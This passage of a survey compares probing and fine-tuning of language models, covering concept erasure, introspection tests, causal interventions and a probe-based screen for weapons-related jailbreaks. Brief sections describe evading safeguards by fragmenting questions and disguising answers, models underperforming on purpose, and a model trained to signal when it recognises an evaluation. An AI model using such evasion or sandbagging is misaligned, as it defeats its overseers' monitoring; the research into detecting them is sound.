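Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes pick up features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's high accuracy on a property does not imply that the model uses it. These conclusions are compatible, because the first study found a property that its model used, and the second found some that BERT used at its last layer and two that it apparently did not.

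The choice of test explains much of the difference. Giulianelli and colleagues tested the choice between "suggest" and "suggests", which a model cannot make without the subject's number. Their correction made almost no difference across ordinary text. Elazar and colleagues measured the prediction of all words, and a model that can already see a word doesn't need phrase boundaries to repeat it.

The two interventions can also mislead in opposite ways. Pushing a representation along a direction may change the output even if the model normally relies on something else. Deleting a direction may have no effect because the model has a second copy of the information or can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

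A property that is easy to extract is often one that the model uses. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property if it was easy to extract, as measured by description length.

### More precise erasure

INLP removes so many directions because it follows the coefficients of trained classifiers. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that removing so many is unnecessary. Under cross-entropy and other convex losses, a linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the classes' average representations differ, so it is enough to make the averages equal. For two classes, projecting out the mean-difference direction does this in one step, as in the toy example. A classifier's w usually points in a somewhat different direction, so removing it leaves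 the averages unequal and the next probe succeeds again.

LEACE finds the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all representations. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's representations, compared with 360 for INLP.

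Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the original experiment. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the average of that class minus the average of the rest. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of words BERT got right after targeted removal, and the second is the percentage after random removal. Without any removal, BERT got 94.1% right.

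| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the control failed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this to INLP's lack of precision, but the control was also partly responsible because random removal changed the vectors more. In the version with hidden words, which showed the same pattern, 738 of INLP's projections for grammatical relations removed only 425 dimensions because many overlapped. Random directions almost never overlap like this. The edited vectors had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.50 after INLP and 0.19 after random removal, where 1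 would mean an unchanged direction.

The newer methods avoid the problem because they remove so little. Tests with these methods confirm that BERT's word predictions depend on part of speech and grammatical relations, but the effect is much smaller than in the original figures. Its size is still uncertain, since removing grammatical relations lowers performance by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE.

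More precise erasure also changes which layers seem to matter. Removing part of speech from a single BERT layer with LEACE had little effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas with INLP the largest effect was at layer 6. Probes extract part of speech best from earlier layers, so the layer where a property is easiest to extract is not necessarily the one where the model depends on it most.

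Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech at every layer of several larger models, to stop later layers from rebuilding it. They measured how many bits each model needed to predict a byte of text; fewer bits mean better predictions. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the number rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random erasure left it at 0.69. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 needed when predicting each token from its overall frequency, without context. Losing part of speech should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so the erasure must have disrupted the Pythia model in other ways too.

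LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors, but a model's later layers are nonlinear. Even a linear score can still carry some information, since equal class averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Suppose three texts of one class all score 0, and three of the other score −2, 1 and 1. Both averages are 0, but a text from the second class outscores one from the first in two-thirds of the pairs.

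Researchers can also measure how well an edit works. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) gives each intervention a completeness score C, for how fully it changes the target property, and a selectivity score S, for how well it leaves other properties alone (a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity). Reliability is 2CS / (C + S), so an edit that does nothing scores 0 despite its perfect selectivity. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses these scores to compare a new probe-based editing method with three older ones on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a small Pythia model, and reports perfect completeness for the new method. But the selectivity score comes from further probes, so a high reliability score shows that an edit changed the right probe readings, but not how the model uses the property.

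### The model's own report

A more direct way to compare what a probe can extract with what a model can express is to alter a representation and ask the model about it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 models nine numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly". While the model processed them, the researchers added a vector v to the representation of every token in one sentence:

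h_t ← h_t + α r v

where v has length 1, r is the typical length of a representation at that layer, and α sets the strength. The vector stood for a concept such as volcanoes in half of the trials and was random in the others. The prompt then asked which sentence had been altered, and the researchers took the highest-scoring digit from 1 to 9 as the answer. A linear probe tried to identify the sentence from the representation of the prompt's last token. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

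The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model with α = 4 and the probe at layer 24.

| Stage of training | Layer where the vector was added | Probe, per cent correct | Model's answer, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1 | 89.6 |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1 | 37.7 |

Early in training, a probe could extract the location almost perfectly while the model's answers were no better than guessing. Even before training, the probe could extract some of this information, and was right 37.2 per cent of the time. In other networks with random weights, a probe could locate the altered sentence more often than chance 256 tokens after the end of the list, with no question in the prompt.

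The early gap is not very surprising, because after 8.4 billion tokens a model has seen only a tiny part of its training text and may be unable to answer questions of any kind. The comparison at layer 6 is more informative, because the finished model can do the task when the vector enters at layer 0. The probe also learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model had none.

Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can answer correctly in this test without a general ability to inspect its own processing, since the altered sentence leaves a trace that even a linear probe can detect. They add that they have not shown that the model uses that trace. To show this, they would need to erase what the probe finds and check whether the model's answers get worse.

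### States the model never reaches by itself

Even a successful intervention may mislead, because the edited representation may be unlike anything the model produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with representations that all lie within a circle of radius 1. An edit that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both points on the circle's edge, produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle, √2 from its center. They found that three common methods, including edits along a mean-difference direction, also produce representations in language models that differ from the models' natural ones.

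Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies a representation by a matrix M, and Mv = 0, then adding v to the representation doesn't change the result. Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that ordinary text never triggers. The model may then give the expected answer for a reason unrelated to how it normally works.

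Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily an edit can produce the intended answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. In four language models, they planted pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts and became active only when an edit pushed the model beyond its usual range. In one task the models chose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and in another they chose "he" or "she". Liu and Chen then ran a popular method for finding the direction that best produces the intended answer when copied from one prompt to another. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when these drove individual neurons out of their normal range.

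Measuring how far an edited representation lies from natural ones did not identify the false successes. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural representation had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, so false successes tended to lie closer to natural representations than real successes did. Liu and Chen got better results by forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges and measuring how much of the model's decision disappeared. This worked well except when every neuron in the pathway stayed within its own range and only their combination was unusual.

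Planted pathways show that this kind of failure is possible but don't measure how common it is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one search on the "is" or "are" task, but Liu and Chen had barred that search from using the directions that normally carry the information. A hidden pathway is also a less likely explanation when an edit has to produce a complicated response, such as the full set of legal moves on an altered Othello board, than when it only has to change which of two words the model chooses.

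## How fine-tuning evaluation works and where it differs

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike the interventions in the previous section, which only edit its representations for a single test. A fine-tuning score therefore measures the retrained model and is only indirect evidence about the original.

### The two procedures as optimizations

Let θ stand for the model's weights and θ₀ for their values after pretraining. Let f_θ(x) be the representation of text x, g_φ a classifier with parameters φ, and ℓ a loss such as cross-entropy. Training a probe on n labelled examples means finding

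min over φ of (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(g_φ(f_θ₀(x_i)), z_i)

and fine-tuning means finding

min over φ and θ of (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(g_φ(f_θ(x_i)), z_i), starting from θ = θ₀

If both methods use the same kind of classifier, fine-tuning can reach every solution the probe can, because it can leave the model's weights θ at their pretrained values θ₀. Its lowest possible training loss is therefore never higher than the probe's. But training often stops before it reaches the minimum, and a low training loss doesn't guarantee good results on new examples.

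If a frozen model computes the same vector for a positive film review and a negative one, no probe can tell them apart, but fine-tuning can change the weights until the vectors differ. A high score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect what the model learned in pretraining, what it learned from the task's examples, or both. One check is to train the same network from random weights on the same examples, which shows what score it reaches without pretraining.

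Another check is to fine-tune the model on labels it cannot have seen before. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) start with a relation the model already knows, such as which continent a city is in, and give each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tune the model on the new labels for some cities, without mentioning continents, and test it on the others. The model learns the labels from the examples, but to label the other cities correctly it has to use what it already knew about their continents.

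Across eleven models and 70 relations, the new labels carried over better when a linear probe could accurately decode the original relation before fine-tuning. This held even after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how accurately the model could state the original facts. So a model can state a set of facts accurately but represent them in a form that further training cannot easily build on.

### Which of the usual contrasts are essential

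Zhu and colleagues contrast the two methods by whether the data are realistic or diagnostic, how broad and large the datasets are, and whether the aim is high performance, as in fine-tuning, or faithful interpretation, as in probing.

None of these follows from the two formulas, which differ only in whether θ can change. Researchers can train a probe on any labelled data, including data for a practical task. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) compares two ways of pretraining a text model by freezing each model and training a small classifier on five GLUE tasks, which others use for fine-tuning. Probing on practical tasks is routine in work on images. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), on dividing cells in tissue samples, calls linear probing a standard benchmark of how useful a model's features are for new tasks.

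Fine-tuning can also help interpret a model. Mehri and Schütze fine-tuned on labels that have no practical use because their only aim was to learn how a model's knowledge is organized.

Probes can be trained on smaller datasets than fine-tuning requires, but probing datasets are not always smaller in practice. The 2018 probing tasks each have 100,000 training sentences, far more than the about 2,500 examples in RTE, a GLUE task.

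Freezing the weights matters for interpretation because it lets researchers compare layers, whereas a fine-tuning score covers the whole network at once. It also reduces the compute that probing needs, though by less than is usually reported.

### What each method costs

Zhu and colleagues report that fine-tuning one model on six GLUE tasks took around 30 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). A single task with a very large training set took more than half of that time, while the two smallest tasks took about a quarter of an hour each. When they probed the same model on seven tasks at all 12 layers, computing and storing the representations took 0.7 GPU hours, and training the probes took 1.3 hours on an ordinary processor.

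Most of this difference comes from the amount of data. The 0.7 hours is the time needed for about 1 per cent of the probing sentences, but Zhu and colleagues stored representations for all of them, which took about 60 GPU hours, twice as long as the fine-tuning. Storing representations took roughly 3 to 5 minutes per 1,000 sentences, and fine-tuning took 2 to 6 minutes.

With efficient code, probing should still take less computation than fine-tuning on the same data. A model with N weights needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process a token and about 6N to train on it. Three passes of fine-tuning therefore take about 18N operations per token. Running the model once to store its representations takes about 2N, however many probes the researcher then trains on them.

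Some fine-tuning methods need less compute, which brings them closer to probing. LoRA, for example, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so it may train about as few parameters as a probe. But it still has to run the model on every training example in each pass over the data and send gradients back through the layers.

### Grammar by 100 million words, practical tasks after a billion

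*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest example of probes and fine-tuning giving different results for the same models. It compares versions of RoBERTa pretrained on very different amounts of text. Twelve were pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, with three models at each size. The comparison also includes the public RoBERTa-base model, pretrained on about 30 billion words, and three networks with random weights.

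The researchers tested all 16 models in four ways. The fine-tuning tasks came from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and included answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Method | What the researchers trained | Where scores improved |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on ten edge-probing tasks | A small neural probe on the frozen model | 90 per cent of the overall gain came by 20 million words |
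| Description length on the same tasks | The same kind of probe | Most of the gain came by 100 million words |
| BLiMP, choosing the grammatical sentence | Nothing | Mostly between 1 million and 100 million words |
| Fine-tuning on five SuperGLUE tasks | The whole model | Fastest beyond 1 billion words on most tasks |

Scores on syntax tasks made 90 per cent of their gain by about 10 million words of training text, while scores on tasks about meaning were still rising slightly after 100 million. On BLiMP, models trained on 100 million words were within 9 points of human accuracy, and 300 times as much text added only 6 points. SuperGLUE scores, with one possible exception, showed no clear sign of levelling off even at 30 billion words.

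Probes may pick up some of what makes a model useful, since one of the ten probing tasks, the Winograd task, behaved like the fine-tuning tasks. It tests ambiguous pronouns, such as the "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The probe's score rose substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues infer that learning common-sense knowledge takes more text than learning grammar, and that this knowledge may explain much of the late improvement on SuperGLUE.

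If so, the difference comes more from what the tests covered than from the choice between probing and fine-tuning. The study can't settle this, because it used probes almost entirely for grammar and meaning within a sentence, and fine-tuning only for practical tasks. Probing the frozen models on SuperGLUE and fine-tuning them on the edge-probing tasks would separate the two effects. The Winograd evidence is also thin, since it comes from one noisy task that the description-length probes failed to learn at all.

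Zhang and colleagues' second explanation is that a model may represent a feature long before it uses it. They cite an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, who fine-tuned RoBERTa models on examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. Models learned to represent the grammatical features from little text, but needed far more before they relied on them over the superficial ones. This matches the distinction between extractable and used properties, and such a delay would produce a real gap between probing and fine-tuning even on the same subject matter.

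The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words also changes more than the amount of text. RoBERTa-base was trained on news and web pages as well as the encyclopedia articles and books used for the smaller models. An earlier study of T5, a Google model, found that training on about 500 million words gave nearly the same SuperGLUE performance as training on 34 billion. Every model in that study trained for the same number of steps, so the smaller datasets were repeated many times, whereas the small RoBERTa models stopped training early. Zhang and colleagues accept that the amount of distinct text may matter less than the length of training.

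### When a probe's accuracy stops rising

A probe that reaches its maximum accuracy early in pretraining can't show what the model learns afterwards. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran into this problem in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, which used probes on 37 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy across the layers reached 94 per cent by step 4,000, after about 8 billion tokens, and hardly changed over the remaining 32,000 steps.

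Reblitz-Richardson proposes measuring how much random noise the probe can tolerate. For each layer, the critical noise is

σ* = the smallest σ at which accuracy on h + ε falls below 0.6

where h is the representation and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in every dimension. A low σ* means that the property is "fragile". It may lie close to the probe's decision boundary, for instance, so that a small disturbance flips the answer.

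Before any correction for scale, the average σ* fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, and late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. But the values in late layers are about eight times as large, so the same noise disturbs them less. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size, the average σ* was nearly flat, at 13.8 and 15.0, and the ratio between late and early layers fell to about 2. This correction removes most of the evidence that fragility reveals changes that continue after accuracy has levelled off, though the paper's introduction still presents it that way.

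Reblitz-Richardson used LoRA to fine-tune an early checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on unrelated prose by Darwin. The probes' best accuracy afterwards was 74 or 75 per cent in each case. After correction for scale, a smaller difference in σ* remained, with values of 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two texts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the repeated statements and the stories runs from 0.01 to 0.91, so this difference is only just distinguishable from chance.

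A harder test was more informative than added noise. Word counts alone can separate 86 per cent of the original sentences, which helps explain why the probes did so well so early. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. When a probe was trained on three kinds of pair and tested on a fourth, its accuracy rose from 55 per cent at the start of the model's training to about 82 per cent by step 9,000 and 85 per cent in the finished model, compared with 60 per cent for word counts. Accuracy on this test also levelled off eventually, but it tracked the model's learning for longer and showed that the probe relied on more than single words.

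### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

A researcher can also probe a model before and after fine-tuning to see what the training changed. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for linear probes that use RoBERTa's representations to detect whether two words in a sentence have been swapped. The first fine-tuning task is judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and the second is judging whether a film review is positive.

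| Fine-tuning task | Layers | Probe on the first token | Probe on the average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0–6 | +0.58 | +0.69 |
| Grammaticality | 7–12 | +5.35 | +1.74 |
| Film reviews | 0–6 | −2.41 | −0.23 |
| Film reviews | 7–12 | −7.22 | −4.87 |

The changes are largest in the upper layers. Grammaticality depends on word order and a film review's verdict mostly doesn't, but this difference explains less of the changes than it first seems to. The gain from the grammar task mostly disappears when the probe reads the average of all the tokens. The classifier used in fine-tuning reads only the first token, a special marker, and Mosbach and colleagues found that after fine-tuning this token drew on more of the sentence in the last layers. Much of the apparent gain in grammatical knowledge was therefore information that the model already had in other tokens and now gathered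 in the first one.

A lower probe score is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning may have erased the information or only made it unreadable to a linear probe. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fast suppression of behaviour from a slower drift in the representations. The researchers fit a linear probe using only examples of the rules that were kept, then apply it to the rules that fine-tuning was meant to delete, to test whether the representations of those rules were damaged. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents both sets of rules in the same way.

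Some directions still work after much heavier retraining. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each, a chat model and a model that had learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. On a test set whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that saw only the text. On a second test set, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, but the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't, so they had also kept their tendency to react to alarming language.

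A layer on which probes do badly can still be useful for fine-tuning. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) replaced some of BERT's 12 layers with random weights, then fine-tuned the whole network on one of three GLUE tasks. Linear probes on the first six layers did little better than guessing, yet keeping those layers and randomizing the rest gave much higher fine-tuned accuracy than randomizing everything. Fine-tuning can use a layer's weights as a starting point for learning features that a probe would not find in the layer's current output.

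With only 500 training examples, the layers that helped fine-tuning overlapped more with those that probed well, probably because fine-tuning on so little data changes the weights less. Layer order also mattered, since BERT did little better than a network with random weights when Tamkin and colleagues shuffled its layers before fine-tuning.

The probes in this study may have been undertrained, which would exaggerate the contrast. One of the tasks was classifying film reviews, where words like "dull" and "superb" often reveal the answer, so near-random accuracy in six layers is surprisingly low. The shuffling result doesn't have this problem because it involves no probes.

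### When frozen representations do better on new data

Fine-tuning usually scores higher than probing on new examples of the same kind as the training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which fine-tuning beat linear probing on all 11 image datasets once there were more than 30 training examples per class. The paper also examines what happens when the test images differ from the training images, as when a classifier trained on black bears and sloth bears has to recognise a polar bear.

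| Method | Same kind of images | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The paper explains the reversal with a theorem about simple linear networks. A small example shows how it works. Suppose the correct answer is always y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the ideal feature h = x₁ + x₂. The classifier on top multiplies h by a number v. In every training example, x₂ is 0.

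A probe keeps h fixed and learns v = 2, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning usually starts from an arbitrary v, say 0, and adjusts both v and h. Because x₂ is always 0 in training, its coefficient in h stays at 1. With very small training steps, v ends at about 1.25 and h becomes about 1.6x₁ + x₂. This fits the training data, since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. But for a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

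The fault arises because fine-tuning changes the feature while v is still wrong. If v starts at the probe's value of 2, there is no error left to correct, so the feature doesn't change. This is the reason for training a probe first and then fine-tuning, which had the best averages in both columns.

The theorem requires good pretrained features and test data that differ a lot from the training data, and the results mostly fit those conditions. Probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten datasets with different images. The two exceptions were built to resemble the training data closely, and on one of them fine-tuning led by nearly 10 points. Probing's average lead of 6.9 points overstates the typical case, because three datasets account for almost nine-tenths of it. On the other seven, its average lead was little more than 1 point.

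All of this evidence concerns images, and a probe may not carry over to new data even when the language model's weights are frozen. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) examines probes that estimate how well a language learner writes. Their scores fell by 37.9 per cent on collections of texts they hadn't been trained on, and their average lead over a baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' result, which shows only that fine-tuning can lose more than a probe does.

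### A probe and a fine-tuned classifier on the same job

Companies that screen conversations with AI systems can use either a probe on the model that is answering or a separate model fine-tuned as a classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers compared how well the two catch conversations in which a user has tricked the model into giving information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The probe was linear and read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers fine-tuned one classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another from a model about a third of that size.

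The researchers set each detector to flag 0.1 per cent of a collection of ordinary conversations, then tested it on about 7,000 attempts by people paid to break the safeguards. The probe missed about 1.4 per cent of the attacks, which was better than the smaller fine-tuned classifier and almost as good as the larger one. However, it also flagged more harmless scientific questions, even though all the detectors were set to flag the same share of ordinary conversations.

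The probe needs almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute its representations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B as an example. The model has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each representation, so a linear probe on all the layers would take 2 × 62 × 5,376, or about 667,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, which is about 12,000 times as many. The paper lists 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each representation, which makes about 377,000 operations and a ratio of 21,000, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. The saving depends on the large model already being in use, since running it just for the probe would take more computation than the separate classifier.

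Combining the probe with a fine-tuned classifier worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of the two fine-tuned classifiers. In one arrangement, the probe screened every conversation and the larger classifier checked only the suspicious ones. This let through fewer attacks than running the larger classifier on every conversation, with about a hundredth of the computation. The researchers used the test set to choose how to weight the two detectors, but equal weights did almost as well, so this probably had little effect on the result.

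The experiment is a limited comparison of frozen and updated weights because the probe uses a larger model than either of the fine-tuned classifiers started from. Part of its success may therefore come from better representations. The probe was also trained on labels from another fine-tuned classifier, although labels from the researchers' usual training data gave similar results. The experiment still shows that a probe can do a practical job on realistic data nearly as well as a fine-tuned model, which is evidence against the idea that probing is only for interpretation.

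### Prompting in place of fine-tuning

Most of the fine-tuning results above come from models of BERT's generation. Evaluators of today's largest models rarely fine-tune a separate copy for each benchmark. Instead, they prompt the finished model, sometimes with a few worked examples. Cunningham and colleagues used prompting to measure how much two methods of evading safeguards impair a model. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions. When it had to piece the question together from fragments and disguise its answer, its accuracy fell to 32.3 per cent with one method and 49 per cent with the other.

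One practical reason for the change to prompting is that many strong models are available only through their developers, and people mostly use them by writing prompts, so prompting now resembles deployment more closely than fine-tuning does. Prompting also avoids the problem that the model may have learned the answer from the task's training data. However, its results are sensitive to wording, as already seen with LAMA. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), which used versions of GPT-2, fine-tuned classifiers were less sensitive than prompted models to changes in question format.

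Fine-tuning remains common for narrow classifiers such as Anthropic's, and for models like BERT that don't produce free-form answers. Evaluators also use it to draw out abilities that prompting may not reveal, for example because a model has learned to refuse certain requests or may be underperforming on purpose. Donnelly and colleagues similarly trained a model to write a section sign whenever it recognised an evaluation.

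A high score after fine-tuning does not by itself show that the model already had the ability being tested. If the model was trained on thousands of solved problems, it may have learned the skill from them. Success after training on a handful of examples, on problems of a different kind from those examples, is better evidence that the ability was already there, especially if a weaker model given the same training still fails.

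## Whether probing stands apart from model development

Developers use benchmark scores from fine-tuning or prompting to choose between versions of a model and decide what to change in the next one. In 2022, Zhu and colleagues wrote that probing seemed separate from model development, and they tried to connect the two. Since then, researchers have used probes to track models during training and to screen requests in a commercial product. They have also trained models on labels and rewards from probes.

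### The case for separation

For years, people who built models had little reason to look at probing results. Researchers usually probed finished models, so the results came too late to affect those models. The properties they probed for, such as tense or the depth of a parse tree, came from linguistics, and nobody had shown that a model that scored better on tree depth would do better at practical tasks.

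Belinkov found few cases in which probing had led to a better model. One was a 2020 study of question answering by Cao and colleagues. A question-answering model normally processes the question and the passage together in every layer. Probes and other methods had suggested that lower layers deal with local patterns and higher layers with relations across the whole text. Cao and colleagues therefore had the lower layers process the question and the passage separately, and combined them only in the higher layers. The model can then run its lower layers on a passage once and reuse the result for every question about it.

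In another case, from speech recognition, a 2017 study measured how much information about speech sounds each layer of a recogniser contained. Partly because of this study, Krishna, Toshniwal and Livescu trained the intermediate layers of a later system to predict speech sounds, alongside training the system on its main task.

In both cases, a probing result was only one of several sources for the design idea. Belinkov also mentions a more direct use, proposed in a 2020 study of his own, of choosing a translation model for a particular language by its probing results.

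### Predicting fine-tuning scores

Zhu and colleagues tested whether probe scores could stand in for fine-tuning scores. They started with five 12-layer models: RoBERTa, its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and XLNet. Five models are too few for a regression, so they made five damaged copies of each of the first four by training them further on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 steps. They left XLNet alone because its pretraining already involves reordered text. This gave them 25 models in total.

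They fine-tuned every model on six GLUE tasks. They also probed every layer of every model on seven of the 2018 probing tasks, with 1,200 examples per class. Seven tasks at 12 layers give 84 probe accuracies per model. The prediction is a linear regression on N of these accuracies, S₁ to S_N:

predicted score = θ₀ + θ₁S₁ + … + θ_N S_N

The coefficients θ are the ones that minimise the squared error over the models. The size of a typical error is

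RMSE = √((1/K) Σ_k (predicted score of model k − its actual score)²)

where K is 25. An error of 0.01 is impressive only if the models' scores differ by much more than that. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the same regression on N random numbers per model and reported

error reduction = 100 × (RMSE with random numbers − RMSE with probe scores) / RMSE with random numbers

For example, on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the error was 0.0331 with three probe scores, 42 per cent lower than the error of about 0.057 with three random numbers.

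The table shows results for the three best probe scores, and for all 12 layers on a single probing task. The last column gives the lowest and highest reduction across the seven probing tasks.

| GLUE task | Error, best three scores | Reduction, best three scores (per cent) | Reduction, 12 layers of one task (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another) | 0.0331 | 41.7 | −19.7 to 30.9 |
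| CoLA (is a sentence acceptable) | 0.0053 | 75.7 | 44.2 to 78.6 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same) | 0.0149 | 47.6 | 9.5 to 53.2 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive) | 0.0028 | 72.6 | 22.3 to 53.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 0.0019 | 80.5 | 38.6 to 64.7 |
| QQP (are two questions equivalent) | 0.0125 | 76.8 | 51.5 to 75.6 |

The layers most useful for prediction were not necessarily those where probes were most accurate. Probe scores for tree depth and object number, both at the first layer, were significantly related to the scores on all six tasks. A probe score helps to predict differences between models only if it varies between them, so a layer where every model scores 95 per cent cannot be used for this.

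### How much the search contributed

Selection gave the best three scores an advantage over the random numbers. For each GLUE task, Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 possible sets of three from the 84 scores and reported the best one. For the random numbers, they describe 100 draws and no search for the best.

How much this matters depends on whether the paper measured its errors on models left out of the fitting. It reports fivefold cross-validation, but its figures look like errors on the same models that the regression was fitted to. Adding random inputs to a regression should lower its error on those models and raise its error on left-out ones. With 25 models, going from three random inputs to 12 should in theory lower the fitting error by about 24 per cent. The errors for random numbers implied by the paper's results fall by 22 per cent on average. The reported spread between random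 draws also matches the theory for fitting errors.

If these are fitting errors, searching through random numbers would also have reduced them substantially. The best of 95,284 independent sets of three random numbers would have an error about 40 per cent below the average set's. The actual reduction would be somewhat smaller, because sets drawn from the same 84 scores overlap. Search alone could therefore explain most or all of the reduction on RTE and much of it on MRPC, but not the 73 to 81 per cent reductions on the other four tasks.

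A regression that uses all 12 layers of one probing task involves no search. The reductions from these regressions average 38 to 43 per cent, depending on the probing task. Probe scores therefore contained information about how these 25 models would perform after fine-tuning.

That information may have been simple, however. Training on scrambled text damages both a model's grammar and its usefulness for practical tasks, so a probe score that reflected the amount of damage would predict both. A score that identified the original model would also help, since RoBERTa and its copies all scored above 0.90 on QQP, while most of the other models scored around 0.80.

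Zhu and colleagues checked for this by training a classifier to tell from three probe scores which of the five originals a model came from. It was right at most 8 per cent of the time, whichever set of three scores it used, and they concluded that the copies were sufficiently distinct. But always answering "RoBERTa" would be right 24 per cent of the time, so the low accuracy suggests a fault in the test. For example, each fold could have held out nearly all the copies of one model.

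The winning sets were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the search using probes trained on 400 examples per class, only two of the 18 chosen scores stayed the same, although the average reduction rose slightly, from 65.8 to 67.9 per cent. A developer therefore has no particular set of three probes to adopt. A developer would also want predictions for a new model, and a study of five original models provides little evidence about that.

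### Predicting benchmark scores during training

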